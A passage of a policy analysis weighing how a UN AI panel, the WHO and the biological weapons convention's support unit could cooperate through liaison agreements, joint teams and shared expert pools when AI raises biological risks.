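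| Umbrella office with one coordinator | Does not avoid it, since one person's time is limited | Mostly avoids it, since each body survives | Mostly avoids it | Does not avoid it |

Liaison agreements seem safest, but they also do the least. The WHO's agreement with the UN let it help with the investigation in Syria without either organisation giving up any authority. But an agreement is useless if nobody acts on it, and signing one can require consensus. In February 2026, the biological convention's members could not reach consensus even on naming the WHO as a body to consult.

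Joint teams accomplish more than separate ones because their members see the same evidence. In Iraq, such teams let nuclear and missile inspectors examine one factory together. But the IAEA relied on UNSCOM's aircraft and Baghdad office, so a joint arrangement can reintroduce a single point of failure unless each partner can travel on its own.

A shared pool of technical staff would help most with the shortage of experts, but it is also where AI could most easily crowd out biology. If ten specialists served three bodies, an incident like the Hugging Face breach might occupy all ten for months. Reserving a minimum of their time for each hazard would prevent that, but would leave some of them less busy during an AI emergency. The UN panel already shares staff on a small scale. Three people from the United Nations University helped draft its report, taking instructions on content from the panel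 and on administrative matters from the university. This arrangement lets a body borrow staff without letting their employer influence the findings.

Suppose testers found that an AI model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Under a liaison agreement, the UN panel would warn the WHO and the biological convention's support unit within days. A shared pool of experts could supply a virologist and a machine learning specialist to check the claim. A joint team might visit the company, but only by invitation, because none of these bodies has the right to inspect an AI developer. Cooperation cannot create that right, and a merger would create it only if the merged body's treaty granted it.

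Cooperation also requires each partner to have something to contribute, and the biological convention's support unit is too small to spare anyone. A few new posts for biologists who understand AI would probably help it more than a place in a larger organisation. Governments can arrange this in 2027, when the convention's members hold their review conference and the General Assembly can revise the AI panel's terms. The Assembly can act by majority vote, but the convention's members must agree unanimously.
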